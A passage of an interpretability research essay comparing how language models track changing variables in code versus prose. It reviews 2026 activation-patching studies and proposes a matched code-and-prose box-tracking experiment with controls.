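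Code and prose differ less clearly in how they use names and order. Two functions can each have their own variable `x`, so exact name matching can fail in code. Functions also usually appear before the line that calls them, so reading order isn't always execution order. The boxes task has exact labels and a fixed sequence of operations, which make it more like a program than most prose is. Components that a model uses for both code and the boxes task therefore wouldn't necessarily be used for ordinary stories.

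### Activations compared across formats

No published study appears to have compared one model's activations on the same series of state changes written in code and in prose. A table of related work in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists four studies of representations shared across programming languages or between code and English. These studies cover variable types, arithmetic and general features of the languages, but not variables that change value.

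The closest of the four is *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), who gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward blocks, by how much patching them at the last token changed the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons.

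Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that such failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activations may already have contained the right answer. If so, the corrections show only that the late layers express answers in a common form.

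The experiment also starts too late in the process to test tracking. The researchers selected neurons only from layer 16 onwards in the largest model, and they left the attention heads unchanged when they tested whether those neurons were sufficient. The heads bring the numbers to the last token, and they could do this differently in code than in prose.

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) found a much larger difference between code and prose. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as logical inference and set intersection, in six forms, including English, Chinese, mathematical notation and Python. They replaced the vector at the last token of one form with the vector from another, and measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Across five models, 65 to 73 per cent stayed the same when an English vector replaced one in a mathematical text, but only 16 to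 22 per cent when it replaced one in code. They attribute this to a difference between declarative text, which states what is true, and procedural text, which states what to do.

The measure may mostly reflect what kind of token comes next. An English sentence and a line of Python continue differently even if the model represents their content identically, and the figure for English into Chinese was also low, at 27 to 50 per cent. When Yuan and Su replaced only ten directions that distinguish the concepts, 90 to 96 per cent of the output was preserved. They take this as evidence of a shared subspace, but the output may have been preserved because replacing ten directions out of thousands changes so little. Neither result shows how a model follows a variable through a program.

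### A direct test

A direct test would need programs and texts with exactly the same changes. Python lists make this possible:

```
box_a = ["apple"]
box_b = ["peach"]
box_a.remove("apple")
box_b.append("apple")
```

The prose version describes putting an apple in Box A and a peach in Box B, then removing the apple from Box A and putting it into Box B. Other pairs could cover overwriting, with `box_a = ["watch"]` in code and "Empty Box A and put the watch in it" in prose. The model would first have to answer both versions reliably, because activations from a task it can't do would reveal little about how it tracks values.

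Counting the heads that both versions use wouldn't be enough. Tang and colleagues found different heads with interchangeable functions, and the same head might do nothing more specific than copy a word from earlier in the text. Patching between the formats would be more informative, provided that the two texts contain different objects. Suppose the answer in the code run is "sock", the second object in the program, and the original answer in the prose run is "apple", the first object in the text. The second object in the prose text is "peach". Researchers patch activations at the last token from the code run into the prose run:

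| Answer after the patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| peach | Code and prose represent an object's place in a compatible way |
| sock | The patch carried over the object itself |
| apple | The patch had no effect, or the formats are incompatible |

A patch between two prose texts would show how large an effect to expect when the format stays the same.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) provides useful controls for such an experiment. Shan took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's vectors for "the number before" and "the number after" and added it to the vector for a letter to see whether the answer moved from the next letter to the previous one. The letter always stood for a different number from the one used to compute the difference, so a copied answer couldn't explain success. Shan compared the effect with that of the wrong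 operation, random vectors of the same length and patches that should change nothing. Only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, domains and operations passed in two separate rounds, partly because the model didn't perform many of the tasks accurately enough. Transfer between code and prose could be equally hard to demonstrate.

The position of a successful patch would also matter. If patches between the formats worked at the last token but not at individual lines and sentences, the model would be using the same final retrieval step for both formats but preparing for it differently. For example, it might update a record at each line of code, but do most of the work for prose only when it reaches the question. Wu and colleagues' small transformer and the models in the box studies differ in roughly this way, but they also differ in size and training, so only testing both formats on one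 model could show whether the format causes the difference.
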